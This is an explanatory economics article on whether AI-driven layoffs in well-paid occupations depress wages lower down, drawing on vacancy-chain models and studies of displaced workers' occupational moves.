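# Does Job Loss from AI in Higher Occupations Push Down Wages in Lower Ones?

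## The claim and the steps it depends on

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do for pay. It directly affects the people whose work it replaces, but it can also affect people in occupations that have not been automated. One common claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) will eliminate many well-paid office jobs, that the people who held them will take lower-paid work, and that their arrival will push down wages for everyone already doing that work. This sequence, in which job losses in higher occupations reduce jobs or pay in lower ones, is called a cascade.

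The best-known recent version is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay that the investment research firm Citrini Research published on 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and companies have spent two years replacing office staff with AI. A senior product manager at the software company Salesforce loses her $180,000-a-year job, searches for six months and ends up driving for Uber, where she earns $45,000. Citrini multiplies her case "by a few hundred thousand workers across every major metro". In the memo, these former office workers move into service and gig jobs and push down pay for people there who were already struggling.

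Citrini calls this "a scenario, not a prediction", and the product manager is an invented character. Share prices dipped that week, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay was partly responsible. The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days with *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), in which the strategist Frank Flight disputed how quickly the scenario unfolds. He pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year, that daily use of AI at work was stable, and that a rush to automate would drive up the price of computing power. He also rejected the scenario's collapse in spending, arguing that cheaper production lowers prices and that somebody spends, invests or pays tax on the profits.

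In the reply, Flight did not dispute the middle steps of the story, that laid-off office workers would take service jobs and that they would lower wages there. Citrini offers no evidence for either step beyond the one invented career.

### Ranking occupations

Higher and lower occupations are positions on an occupational ladder, a ranking by typical pay or required skill. Each level is a rung. Analysts can rank occupations by median pay (the wage that half the workers in an occupation exceed), by the education a new entrant usually needs, or by skill content, meaning what the work demands. These rankings mostly agree, and all three place surgeons high and dishwashers low.

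Lift repair ranks very differently by pay, education and skill. It ranks high by pay. The median installer or repairer in the United States earned $106,580 in May 2024, more than twice the $49,500 median for all workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Elevator and Escalator Installers and Repairers*, an entry in the US government's handbook of occupations. It ranks near the bottom by education, since entrants typically need only a high school diploma. By skill, it falls somewhere in the middle. O*NET's *Elevator and Escalator Installers and Repairers*, a profile in a US database of what occupations require, places the work in the band for medium preparation and gives it an importance score of 75 out of 100 for troubleshooting and 66 for critical thinking, but only 44 for writing.

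These differences determine what counts as a fall. Suppose an office worker with a degree loses a job that paid $80,000 and retrains to repair lifts. Apprentices start on about half of what a fully trained mechanic makes, so the worker would earn roughly $53,000 in the first year. After the apprenticeship, which typically lasts four years, the worker may well earn more than the office job paid. The move would then be a temporary fall if occupations are ranked by pay, but a lasting one if they are ranked by education.

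Ranking occupations by pay is also a problem because a cascade is supposed to change wages, so a ranking redrawn every year will shift as the cascade proceeds. It is safer to fix the ranking at a date before the job losses began.

### Displaced, downgraded, underemployed

Displacement is the loss of a job because people no longer do that work there, not because of the worker's conduct or choice. The US government measures it with a survey every two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position or shift. By that definition, 7.4 million Americans lost jobs between January 2023 and December 2025, and 3.3 million of them had held the job for at least three years. None of these reasons is specific to automation, so the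 total does not show how many people lost work to AI.

Downgrading is a worker's move to an occupation that pays less or needs less skill than the one before. It is easy to confuse with a pay cut. In the same survey, about 49% of longer-serving workers who had lost a full-time job and found another were earning at least as much in January 2026 as they had before, down from about 62% two years earlier. Roughly half had therefore taken a pay cut. But a programmer who moves to a smaller firm and writes code for less money has taken a pay cut without being downgraded, and does not push down wages in shops or warehouses.

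Underemployment here means working in a job that needs less education or skill than the worker has, regardless of hours. Most downgraded workers are underemployed, but many underemployed people were never downgraded. For example, a graduate who cannot find a first professional job and works in a café has not moved down from an earlier occupation.

Incumbents are the workers who were already in the lower occupation when displaced workers arrived. Crowding out happens when less-qualified applicants lose out on jobs to more-qualified ones. It affects people looking for work, while incumbents may go on working as before.

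*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) uses the similar phrase "crowding hypothesis", which it takes from the economist Barbara Bergmann's 1974 work, to describe fields where the supply of workers grows faster than demand for their work, so that pay falls. This differs from crowding out, which concerns who gets a job, whatever happens to the wage. The Beijing study finds its crowding among highly educated workers in occupations exposed to AI, at the top of the occupational ladder. That could push some of them into lower occupations, but it is not itself evidence that anyone there has lost pay.

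### Two ways for a loss to travel down

Citrini's story depends on people moving into lower occupations. Someone loses a good job, takes a worse one, and competes with people who already do that work or hope to.

Losing a job in a higher occupation can also put pressure on wages in lower ones without anyone being laid off or moving down. Suppose a claims assessor at an insurance office retires and the firm gives the work to software instead of hiring a successor. The clerk who would have been promoted to assessor stays a clerk, so the receptionist who was waiting for the clerk's job stays a receptionist. Economists call the series of openings that would have followed the retirement a vacancy chain. Without it, more people remain in the lower occupations, which puts the same kind of pressure on wages as newcomers would.

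Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs, get hired and get dismissed alongside people. When AI cost 70% of the human wage, unemployment rose by 4.1 percentage points. Of the 12.2 jobs that people lost on average, dismissals accounted for 7.2 and reduced hiring for 5.0. When AI cost the same as a person, firms dismissed nobody, yet unemployment rose by 9.2 points, entirely because they hired fewer people. The rise was smaller at the lower price because very cheap AI lets firms expand, and expanding firms need more people as well. The simulation shows that a large loss of work is possible without any displaced workers, though it cannot establish that real employers behave this way.

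A survey of displaced workers will not pick up the effect of missing openings. The clerk in the insurance office has the same job and pay as last year, and has lost only a promotion. To find such losses, a researcher has to look for upward moves that stopped happening, which is harder than counting people who move into lower occupations.

The graduate in the café fits partly into each story. The graduate's trouble starts, like the clerk's, with a job opening that never appeared. But the graduate then competes for work that needs no degree, as a laid-off product manager would.

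### The conditions for a full cascade

For losses to travel all the way down through the movement of people, four things have to happen:

1. Jobs disappear on a high rung.
2. The people who held them take work on a lower one.
3. Employers there choose them over the applicants they would otherwise have hired.
4. Demand for lower-rung work does not grow enough to absorb the newcomers at the old wage.

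When openings in higher occupations never appear, the claim doesn't depend on displaced workers taking lower jobs or beating other applicants for them. It depends only on the job loss in the higher occupations and the state of demand in the lower ones.

Each condition can hold without the next. Whether AI is causing job losses at all is in dispute. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Peter McCrory, who holds that post, saw no significant effect on the US labour market in July 2026. Even if AI does eliminate jobs, the people who held them may find equally good ones, or none. Of the longer-serving displaced workers in the government survey, 18.3% were unemployed in January 2026 and another 15.7% had stopped looking, retired or otherwise left the labour force, so about a third had no job and were not taking anyone else's.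 Former managers and professionals had found work at almost the same rate as former service workers, 65.3% against 65.2%.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper on why firms may automate too much, summarizes what happens to displaced workers with one number, η (eta), the fraction of their lost wages that they recover through new jobs, government transfers or other sources. At η = 1 they recover all of their lost wages, and above 1 automation has moved them into better-paid work. According to the paper, η has consistently been below 1 in past episodes. Citrini's product manager, whose pay fell from $180,000 to $45,000, has an η of 0.25. A cascade would produce a low η, but so does long unemployment, so η alone doesn't show whether people moved into lower occupations.

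Even if displaced professionals look for lower-paid work, employers may not want them. A restaurant manager might reasonably expect a former product manager to leave as soon as something better turns up, and prefer someone who will stay. In trades such as lift repair, most US states require a licence. Citrini's own example, Uber driving, avoids these obstacles because Uber broadly admits drivers who pass its checks, rather than choosing among candidates for one post. New drivers don't replace existing ones, but the same number of passengers is shared among more cars, so existing drivers wait longer between trips and earn less. The cascade therefore needs the fewest conditions in gig work, which makes gig work a poor guide to restaurants, care homes or warehouses, where an employer must decide to hire each worker.

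Finally, newcomers can find jobs without lowering wages if demand for the work grows. Suppose 30,000 people move into an occupation with a million workers. If employers want 3% more labour at the going wage, they can hire all the newcomers without cutting pay. If demand doesn't grow, how far the wage falls depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the labour employers want for each 1% change in the wage. The wage has to fall by about 2% for employers to hire the extra 3% if the elasticity is 1.5 (ignoring the minus sign), and by about 6% if it is 0.5.

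The effect on wages also depends on how many workers are displaced and how concentrated they are in particular occupations. The government survey implies that about 2.5 million Americans lose jobs through displacement in an ordinary recent year. If Citrini's "few hundred thousand" means 300,000 people nationwide, they would add about an eighth to that flow. They would be hard to notice if they spread across all lower-paid work, but they could do real damage to wages if most of them went into the same two or three occupations.

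Demand for workers in lower occupations may change too. Citadel Securities noted that building data centres was raising employment in construction, which would help to absorb people. But Uber itself warns that robotaxis could mean less work for many drivers in the long run, according to The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026), and Citrini's memo ends with self-driving vehicles taking over the jobs that the first wave of laid-off staff had moved into. Displaced workers also spend less. The product manager has lost $135,000 a year, some of which paid for restaurant meals, taxis and cleaning. On this account, the layoffs that push people into lower occupations also reduce demand for the services those occupations provide. Flight's argument about prices and profits is relevant here, since spending by other people could make up the difference.

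### Three different kinds of harm

"Pushing down wages" can mean several things, which hurt different people. Suppose home-care aides in some town earn $17 an hour and former office workers begin to apply for the job. Employers might give their existing aides a 1% raise that year instead of 3%. They might leave pay alone and fill vacancies with the newcomers, so that the usual applicants go without work. Or they might keep existing aides' wages the same and offer new recruits $16. Incumbents are hurt in the first case, job seekers in the second and new recruits in the third. Employers seldom cut the pay of people who already work for them, so an outright fall in incumbents' wages is the least likely form of harm, and the one that critics of the claim can most easily fail to find.

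Slow wage growth can still cost people a great deal over time. The economist Robert Allen coined the term "Engels' pause" for the decades around 1800 when British output per head rose while wages stagnated. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* that Allen thinks a similar pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, also describes pay growth for the typical US worker since 1979 as anaemic, though it considers technology's effect on the working class generally positive. Slow growth alone is therefore weak evidence of a cascade. Testing for one means comparing wages on the lower rung with what they would have been had the jobs above it survived, which nobody observes directly.

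Averages can mislead in the other direction. If a care company has 100 aide jobs paying $17 an hour and fills ten vacancies with former office workers, whom it pays $19 for their experience, the average wage rises to $17.20. A researcher who looked only at the average would record a raise, but no incumbent is paid more, and the ten people who would otherwise have been hired are still looking for work.

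## How openings and closures pass from job to job

No record shows the promotion that the insurance clerk missed when software replaced the retired assessor. Estimating how many openings disappear this way requires a model of how one opening leads to another. The sociologist Harrison White presented one in *Chains of Opportunity* (1970), a book about careers inside organizations, including those of clergy moving between parishes.

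### Following the vacancy instead of the person

When a large parish loses its minister and hires one from a smaller parish, the vacancy moves down to the smaller parish, which must now find a replacement. The vacancy keeps moving until an employer either abolishes the post or hires someone who leaves no job behind, such as a new graduate or an unemployed person.

White's model assumes that the probability of a vacancy going to someone from a given rung depends only on the vacancy's own rung, not on how the vacancy arose. These probabilities form a grid, Q, in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that a vacancy on rung i goes to someone who leaves a job on rung j. Here is an invented example with three rungs. The last column, which is not part of Q, shows the probability that a chain reaching that rung ends there, which is 1 minus the sum of the row's other entries.

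| Vacancy on | Goes to someone from the top | From the middle | From the bottom | Chain ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top rung | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Middle rung | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Bottom rung | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Start with 100 openings on the top rung. People who already have top-rung jobs take 30 of them and people from the middle take another 30, so 60 new vacancies appear and 40 chains end. Those 60 vacancies lead to 36 more (9 top, 21 middle and 6 bottom), the 36 lead to 21, and so on towards zero. The sum of all these rounds is

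N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

where I, the identity matrix, has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere and stands for the original vacancies. Q gives the vacancies one step later and Q² those two steps later. The inverse on the right is the grid version of the rule that 1 + p + p² + … adds up to 1/(1 − p).

One vacancy on the top rung leads to an expected 1/(1 − 0.3) = 1.429 vacancies on that rung, including the first. It also leads to an expected 1.429 × 0.3/(1 − 0.4) = 0.714 vacancies in the middle and 0.714 × 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.286 at the bottom, for a total of 2.43. If firms decide not to create 100 top-rung openings, about 243 vacancies never appear.

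Only 100 of the 243 lost vacancies are missing jobs. The other 143 would have come from people moving between existing jobs. In the example, 43 people on the middle rung miss a move to the top and 14 on the bottom rung miss a move to the middle. If every chain would have ended with an outsider getting a job, 100 outsiders don't get one. Of these, 57 would have come in at the top, 29 in the middle and only 14 at the bottom.

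### Abolishing a job that someone holds

When a firm abolishes an occupied job, no vacancy opens, so no chain begins. The layoff also adds a job seeker, and the effect on other workers depends on where that person finds work. A laid-off worker who is hired leaves no job behind, which ends a chain that might have continued. Persky, Felsenstein and Carlson (2004), in *Does "Trickle Down" Work?*, cite Gorter and Schettkat, who make the same point about unemployed job seekers in general. Employed people who change jobs leave openings that the unemployed can fill, but when unemployed people find jobs, they use up openings that would have helped the employed.

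In the example, the effect on other workers depends heavily on which jobs laid-off workers take. If firms lay off 100 top-rung workers who all take existing middle-rung openings, other people lose those 100 openings, plus the 67 middle-rung and 67 bottom-rung openings that would have followed. The table compares this with other outcomes, again assuming that the chains would have ended with outsiders getting jobs.

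| What happens to 100 top-rung jobs | Top openings lost to others | Middle | Bottom | Outsiders shut out at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms never open them | 143 | 71 | 29 | 14 |
| Firms lay off the holders, who take other top-rung openings | 143 | 71 | 29 | 14 |
| Firms lay off the holders, who take middle-rung openings | 0 | 167 | 67 | 33 |
| Firms lay off the holders, who take bottom-rung openings | 0 | 0 | 200 | 100 |

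When a laid-off worker takes an equally good job, the effect on other workers is the same as if an opening had never appeared. When the worker instead falls to a bottom-rung job, the layoff removes seven times as many bottom-rung openings. Laid-off workers who find no job take no openings from others.

Automation can also cut a chain partway down. Suppose firms keep creating top-rung jobs but abolish half of the middle-rung posts that fall vacant, so that the middle row of Q becomes 0, 0.2 and 0.1. Then 100 top-rung openings lead to 11 bottom-rung vacancies instead of 29. People at the bottom lose openings even though no one has lost a job and firms create as many top-rung jobs as before.

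### How often employers refill old jobs

Openings pass from job to job only when employers refill the jobs that people leave. *Jobs and Matches* (Schoefer and Mercan, 2019) measures how common this is, using an annual survey in which 7,500 to 15,000 German employers gave the reason for their most recent filled opening. Between 2000 and 2015, 56% of openings were for old jobs whose holders had left, about 35% were for new permanent jobs, and about 8% met a temporary rise in demand. The survey does not cleanly separate quits from dismissals, and it counts cover for maternity leave, so not all of the 56% followed a move to another job.

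Schoefer and Mercan also compared quits with hiring at West German workplaces of at least 50 employees from 1993 to 2008. After allowing for lasting differences between workplaces and nationwide changes from year to year, they found that each additional quit at a workplace was associated with 0.74 to 1.0 additional hires there. Almost all of the extra hiring came in the same year as the quit, which makes it unlikely that earlier hiring had driven people to leave.

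If 56% of openings refill old jobs, the other 44% are new jobs, which implies a chain of roughly 2.3 openings for each new job, including the new job itself. This is probably too high, because some refilled jobs opened when a worker retired or went on leave, and those openings start chains instead of continuing them.

American data give a slightly shorter chain. *Vacancy Chains* (Elsby, Michaels and colleagues, 2022) uses confidential government records on US workplaces to estimate that about 45% of hires replace people who quit. It counts replacement hires at each workplace in each quarter as the smaller of the number of people who quit and the number hired. If seven people quit and five were hired, all five count as replacements. The measure does not distinguish between types of job, so a salesperson hired after a programmer quits also counts as a replacement. Under the strictest definition,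 which counts hires only at workplaces whose staff numbers did not change over the quarter, the share falls to 7.5%, mainly because large employers rarely end a quarter with exactly as many staff as they started with.

Still, many workplaces seem to aim for a fixed number of staff. About 55% of those in the records had the same number of employees from one quarter to the next, and 29% had the same number four years later. Even workplaces that kept their numbers constant over two years hired the equivalent of 35% of their workforce, mostly after quits and other voluntary departures. Such a firm could shrink considerably without layoffs by using software to do the work of people who leave.

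Elsby and colleagues argue that firms refill positions because setting up a new one is costly, since the firm must equip it and fit its tasks into the organization. When somebody quits, the firm has already paid that cost, so refilling the position is cheaper than creating another. In their model, the most productive firms create positions, firms in the middle only replace people who leave, and the least productive firms let their workforce shrink. A chain starts with a new position at an expanding firm. It ends when a firm hires an unemployed person, or a worker whose old firm does not refill the job. The average new position produces about two hires.

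A chain of two hires does not necessarily reach two levels down the occupational ladder. This model ranks firms by how much an additional worker would add to output, so a nurse who leaves a struggling hospital for a thriving one moves up the ranking without changing occupation. The German and American estimates show that one missing opening leads to others, but not how far down the occupational ladder the effect goes.

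Openings and closures also pass between jobs through promotions within a firm. In *Vacancy Chains with Endogenous Ports of Entry*, Forsythe and Mun used résumés and job advertisements to estimate that firms fill about half of their skilled openings by promotion, then recruit at entry level to replace the person promoted. The senior opening may never be advertised, so outsiders see only the junior one. If the senior job disappears, so does the junior opening, which is one possible reason for reduced hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs.

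### Do chains create or destroy jobs?

A chain moves people between jobs, but it may not change how many people have one. The economist Robert Hall raised this objection to an earlier model with a fixed number of jobs. He argued that if unemployment is steady, each person who leaves it for a job must be matched by someone who becomes unemployed, so the chain never really ends. A count of vacancies measures moves and may not measure employment.

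Schoefer and Mercan answered by letting the number of jobs vary. In their model, refilling an old job adds to total openings unless it discourages some firm from creating a new one. They reviewed 15 empirical studies and concluded that this discouragement is small in the short run. Some of those studies examined closures and found that when certain employers cut back sharply, others in the same area did not expand to hire the available workers. That is bad for displaced workers, although it leaves open what happens over several years, when pay has had time to adjust.

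Chains can therefore deepen a downturn. People who fear for their prospects stay in their jobs, so the jobs they would have left never open. US job openings fell by about 30% in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Schoefer and Mercan calculated that they would have fallen by about 20% if openings for vacated jobs had held steady. The calculation applies the German 56% share to American data and assumes that job creation would have been the same either way, so it indicates how large the effect could be.

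### Chain lengths by wage

Persky and colleagues wanted to know whether subsidies for well-paid jobs help poorer workers. No American data set followed a job from one holder to the next, so they used a long-running University of Michigan household survey, which recorded about 600 usable job changes a year, including promotions, from 1987 to 1993. They sorted jobs into five groups by hourly wage, worked out where the people taking jobs in each group had come from, and applied the same matrix calculation as in the example above.

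| Hourly wage (1992 dollars) | Share of vacancies going to people with no job in the area | Vacancies per new job | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.50–40.00 | 27% | 3.48 | 2.33 |
| 16.40–25.50 | 23% | 3.48 | 2.23 |
| 10.50–16.40 | 33% | 2.73 | 1.91 |
| 6.70–10.50 | 39% | 2.28 | 1.66 |
| 4.25–6.70 | 65% | 1.53 | 1.26 |

The lower limits leave out job changes within the same firm and wage group, because some people may have reported an ordinary pay rise as a new job. With or without these changes, chains that start with better-paid jobs are longer. Unemployed people and people outside the workforce fill more than half of the worst-paid vacancies, and they leave no job behind to refill.

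Long vacancy chains do not necessarily reach the lowest-paid jobs. Of the 3.48 vacancies that follow from a new job in the top group, 2.60 are in the top two groups and only 0.36 are in the lowest two. Persky and colleagues concluded that "trickle down just is not very strong". By their estimate, suppressing 100 jobs in the top group would remove about 36 openings paying less than $10.50 an hour, and fewer if the lower limits are more accurate.

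But this understates how far the chains reach when jobs are lost nationwide. Persky and colleagues studied local economies, so their chains stop when someone moves in from elsewhere. A person who leaves Ohio for a job in Chicago ends the Chicago chain but may well leave a vacancy in Ohio. People from outside the area take 20% of top-group vacancies, and the study's figures imply that about 60% of chains that start in the top group end this way. Many of these chains would continue in another state.

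The estimates are also a poor guide to layoffs because the matrix leaves out moves to lower-paid jobs. Between 4% and 11% of the vacancies in the lower four groups went to someone who had previously earned more. Persky and colleagues reasoned that a new job does not cause anyone to move down, so they reassigned these cases to the other sources in proportion. That makes sense for studying job creation, but these downward moves are the ones that matter when jobs close.

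Another assumption is that the probabilities stay fixed. Persky and colleagues tested it by comparing 1987–1990, when unemployment averaged 5.5%, with 1990–1993, when it averaged 7%. Most of the differences were small, but chains from the second-highest group shortened from 3.88 vacancies to 3.07, and the share of the worst-paid vacancies that went to unemployed people rose from 20.5% to 28.9%. A deeper slump changes the probabilities more. Elsby and colleagues found that replacement hiring fell from nearly 48% of US hires in 2007 to about 35% at the low point of the recession that followed.

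Shorter chains spread a loss less widely. If every entry of Q in the three-rung example fell by a fifth because employers were hiring more outsiders, 100 suppressed top-rung openings would remove about 190 vacancies instead of 243, and 12 bottom-rung vacancies instead of 29. This doesn't make a slump easier for people at the bottom. Employers are hiring more outsiders because more people are out of work, some of whom have come down from higher rungs.

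These calculations leave out wages. Persky and colleagues assume that pay is fairly rigid and that many people are working below their ability, so an additional job changes who works where but not what the work pays. Vacancy chains can be used to estimate how many openings a care home will lose, but not whether it will then offer lower wages.

### Why well-paid and badly paid jobs end up helping the same people

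*Contrasting the Local and National Demographic Incidence of Local Labor Demand Shocks* (Mansfield, 2024) follows the effects across the whole country without using fixed probabilities. It models the labour market as a matching of workers to jobs. It groups workers by age, location of last job, and earnings quartile, with a separate category for those who had been unemployed, and jobs by location and the employer's industry, size and average pay. The data are US government employment records from 19 states, with 24.2 million observations for 2012–2013.

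When a certain kind of worker and a certain kind of job are matched far more often than chance would predict, Mansfield infers that the match is worth more to worker and employer combined than the alternatives. The reason could be skill, taste or the cost of moving house, and the method works without distinguishing between them. The largest such advantage comes from staying in the same job, which workers did about 2,700 times as often as random matching would predict.

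Mansfield then simulated adding 250 jobs to one census tract, a neighbourhood with about 2,500 jobs on average, and calculated who would work where once every position had been filled again. The simulations covered 32 kinds of employer in each of 300 tracts. Workers from the top quarter of earners take over 26% of the new jobs at high-paying firms, but under 5% of those at low-paying firms. Across the country, however, unemployed and low-paid workers receive almost the same share of the eventual gains in either case, with only one or two percentage points more when the new jobs are at low-paying firms.

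Part of the reason is that openings become less like the original job as they pass from worker to worker. An engineer who joins a new high-paying firm may leave a job at an ordinary one, and the person who takes that job may come from another industry or town. After a few moves, the openings resemble typical American jobs, whatever the original employer was like. Mansfield's figures for industry show how quickly this happens. People already working in the new employer's industry make up 9.6% of workers. They receive 23.7% of the employment gains in the employer's own tract, but only 6.6% of the gains nationwide.

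The rest of the explanation is that adding 250 jobs employs 250 people who would otherwise have been out of work, and few high earners are in that position. In the 2012–2013 data, 1.6% of the top quarter of earners became unemployed from one year to the next, compared with 5.6% of the bottom quarter. A new high-paying firm mostly gives well-paid people better jobs, and the jobs they leave provide the additional employment for people further down.

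Close to the new employer, the type of job still matters a lot. Unemployed people in the same tract gain the equivalent of about $525 a year from new jobs at low-paying firms and about $350 from jobs at the highest-paying ones. But only 0.55% of the net employment gain goes to people from the tract, and 62% goes to people in other states. The spread of gains beyond the local area helps reconcile Mansfield's result with the weak trickle-down that Persky and colleagues found, since they followed chains only to the edge of the local area.

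### Closures are not openings in reverse

Mansfield simulated closures that removed 250 jobs either from large, high-paying manufacturers or from large, low-paying shops and wholesalers. The two kinds of closure had fairly similar effects on employment among the unemployed and the low-paid. People who were already unemployed bore 36.3% of the national employment loss when a factory closed and 39.1% when a store did. They did not work at the business that closed, but they would have found jobs somewhere had it stayed open.

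The losses also spread beyond the factory's own industry. Manufacturing workers bear 88.2% of the employment losses within the tract but only 13.5% of those nationwide. Better-paid and more experienced workers who lose their jobs mostly find others, and people with less to offer employers miss out on those jobs. Among workers in other states, those in the bottom quarter of earners are ten times as likely as those in the top quarter to be out of work because of the closure. This pattern of who ends up without a job is close to the cascade.

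Once the losses include pay, the cost of searching and everything else that makes one job better than another, manufacturing workers bear 45.4% of the national loss, and those in the tract lose the equivalent of $18,699 a year each. Averaged over all workers in the tract, a factory closure causes a loss of $5,624 a year, while opening the same factory brings a gain of $150. A new employer has to recruit and train whomever it hires, local or not, so being nearby is only a modest advantage. A closure ends job matches in which the employer and the worker have both already invested. In a companion paper with Carballo, Mansfield found that this asymmetry disappears if keeping a worker is worth no more than hiring a similar one.

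The unemployed and low-paid bear much of the lost employment, although displaced workers bear a large part of the lost income. When someone loses a factory job and takes a worse one, both they and the person who would otherwise have had the worse job suffer a big loss, but only the second person's loss counts as lost employment.

Mansfield tested the model on 421 real openings and closures of at least 100 jobs between 2003 and 2012, forecasting each one using only data from before it happened. When the forecasts were judged on the exact neighbourhood and type of job, they put about 35% of local workers in the wrong category. Most of these errors were near misses, and the share fell to 2.3% when places were grouped by distance and differences between employers were ignored.

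The employment result also depends on an assumption. In the main version of the model, other employers keep the same number of positions, so a closure that removes 250 jobs must leave 250 more people out of work. The simulation estimates who they are but cannot show whether other employers would create jobs for them. When Mansfield allowed firms to adjust to the change in labour costs, the average opening of 250 jobs shrank only to 246, though that calculation covers a single year and uses an estimate of firms' response taken from studies of the minimum wage.

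Job losses from AI would also differ from the simulated closures, which remove between 125 and 500 jobs from a single neighbourhood. In the simulations, losses grow almost in proportion to the number of jobs removed. A lost opening can turn into a loss of ordinary jobs after a few moves because the labour market elsewhere carries on as usual. If firms across the country stopped hiring programmers in the same year, a programmer in Denver could not find a programming job in Dallas either. Fewer programmers would move to other programming jobs, and more would have to look in other occupations at the same time. Mansfield's data cannot show which occupations, because the records for most workers list neither occupation nor education.

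## Where workers go after layoffs and offshoring

Mansfield's records show who ends up out of work after a closure, but not which occupations displaced workers enter. Other researchers, using data on each worker's occupation before and after a layoff, have found that most displaced workers who get new jobs do not end up in lower-paid occupations. A large minority do, and they suffer most of the lasting loss of income.

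### How many people fall, and how far

The longest run of American evidence comes from the government's surveys of displaced workers. In *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions*, Huckfeldt (2021) used the surveys from 1984 to 2018 to study 24,920 people who had lost a full-time job in the previous three years and found another. Huckfeldt ranked more than 300 occupations by average wage and counted how many people moved down the ranking and how many moved up, then repeated the count with the occupations merged into six broad groups and into three. The table gives the shares for white male college graduates, the reference group in the regressions.

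| Occupations divided into | Moved down, normal times | Moved down, recession | Moved up, normal times | Moved up, recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 300 occupations | 27.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 24.2% |
| Six groups | 11.0% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 9.0% |
| Three groups | 9.0% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 6.7% |

In normal times, these graduates were almost as likely to move up the detailed ranking as down it. Recessions pushed more people down, while the changes in upward moves are too small to distinguish from chance. Most falls were short. When Huckfeldt used six or three broad groups instead, only about one in ten graduates moved to a lower group. Many who dropped in the detailed ranking must therefore have stayed in the same broad kind of work, as a marketing manager would by becoming a public relations specialist.

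Errors in the survey probably inflate the detailed figures for both upward and downward moves. Clerks assign occupation codes to the old and new jobs without comparing them, so two descriptions of the same work can get different codes. These false changes are as likely to look like a move up as a move down, and fewer of them appear in figures for broad occupational groups.

These shares give a rough idea of how many people move to lower occupations. About 65 of every 100 American managers and professionals displaced between 2023 and 2025 had work in January 2026. If Huckfeldt's normal-times shares applied to those 65, about 18 of the original 100 would now be in a lower-paid occupation, and six or seven would be in a lower broad group. This is probably an undercount, because Huckfeldt studied only people who went from one full-time job to another, which excludes, for example, a former manager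 who now drives for Uber 20 hours a week.

Displaced workers who moved to lower occupations lost far more pay than the others. Outside recessions, they earned about 17% less per week in the new job than in the old one, after inflation, while those who stayed in their occupation or moved up earned about 5% less. Losses were larger for all three groups when workers lost their jobs in a recession, at about 10% for those who stayed and 22% for those who moved down.

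There is no sign that workers who move to a lower-paid occupation after losing a job climb back within two to three years. If they did return quickly, as a product manager might after driving a taxi for a few months, any pressure on taxi drivers' pay would soon pass. Huckfeldt found that 28.6% of people who had lost their jobs within two years of the interview were in a lower-paid occupation, compared with 30.5% of those who had lost them two to three years before it. Among those displaced two to three years earlier in a recession, the ones who had moved down were still earning about 24% less than before, compared with 7% less for the others.

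Huckfeldt followed people for longer, using 1968 to 1997 data from a long-running household survey. Huckfeldt compared workers who lost their jobs with workers who had not been dismissed in the previous ten years, and separated those who changed occupation, in any direction, from those who did not. Annual earnings initially fell by 42% for those who changed occupation and by 21% for those who did not. Workers who stayed in their occupation were 6.4% behind after one year, and the gap then became too small to distinguish from zero. Those who changed occupation were still earning about 10% less ten years later.

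Huckfeldt's explanation is that employers require more skill from new hires in a recession. Filling a skilled job costs money, and the firm recovers the cost only if the new hire is good enough at the work. People who fall just below the higher requirement start looking for jobs in which their skill makes no difference. If this is right, the same number of AI layoffs would send more people into lower occupations in a recession than in a boom.

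Workers can also take a large pay cut without being downgraded. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied people in Washington State who lost jobs in the slump that followed the 2008 financial crisis. They found that 70% of them moved to employers that paid comparable workers at least as much as the old employer did, but these people still suffered substantial wage losses. Lachowska and colleagues attribute more than half of the losses to the end of a good match between a particular worker and a particular employer. For example, a bank analyst who knows one bank's systems and clients well may earn less as an analyst at another bank. This explanation can overlap with Huckfeldt's, since a person who changes occupation also loses the old match.

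### Moving to a job that uses less skill

Pay is only one way to rank occupations. Robinson (2011), in *Occupational Mobility, Occupation Distance and Specific Human Capital*, ranked them by what the work demands, using a US government catalogue in which analysts had rated 12,741 jobs on more than 50 characteristics, such as numerical ability and finger dexterity. Many of these ratings rise and fall together, so Robinson reduced them to four underlying skills, related to general intelligence, fine motor control, physical strength and vision. Each occupation then has four scores, and the distance between two occupations A and B is

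d = √[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + (a₃ − b₃)² + (a₄ − b₄)²]

where a₁ to a₄ are the scores of A and b₁ to b₄ are those of B. A distance of zero means that the two occupations have identical scores.

Robinson applied the measure to people who had lost their jobs when a plant closed, using the same government surveys as Huckfeldt. About 60% of them had changed occupation, but most had not gone far. Among those who changed occupation, 47% of men and 59% of women moved a distance below 1. When Robinson simulated workers moving to jobs at random, only 29% of men's changes of occupation and 31% of women's were that short. Two jobs picked at random from within a single occupation differ by 0.7 on average, and 29% of the men and a third of the women who changed occupation moved less than that.

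The distance formula doesn't distinguish moves up from moves down, so Robinson also looked at the change in each score. Among displaced men who changed occupation, the intelligence score fell by 0.15 on average and the strength score rose. Intelligence had a much higher price than strength in a simple wage regression, so Robinson reads this combination as a demotion. Displaced women's scores fell on all four skills, though intelligence fell by only 0.05. These changes are small compared with the average distance between old and new occupations, about 1.1 for men and 0.94 for women. The average changes combine large falls, sideways moves and some promotions.

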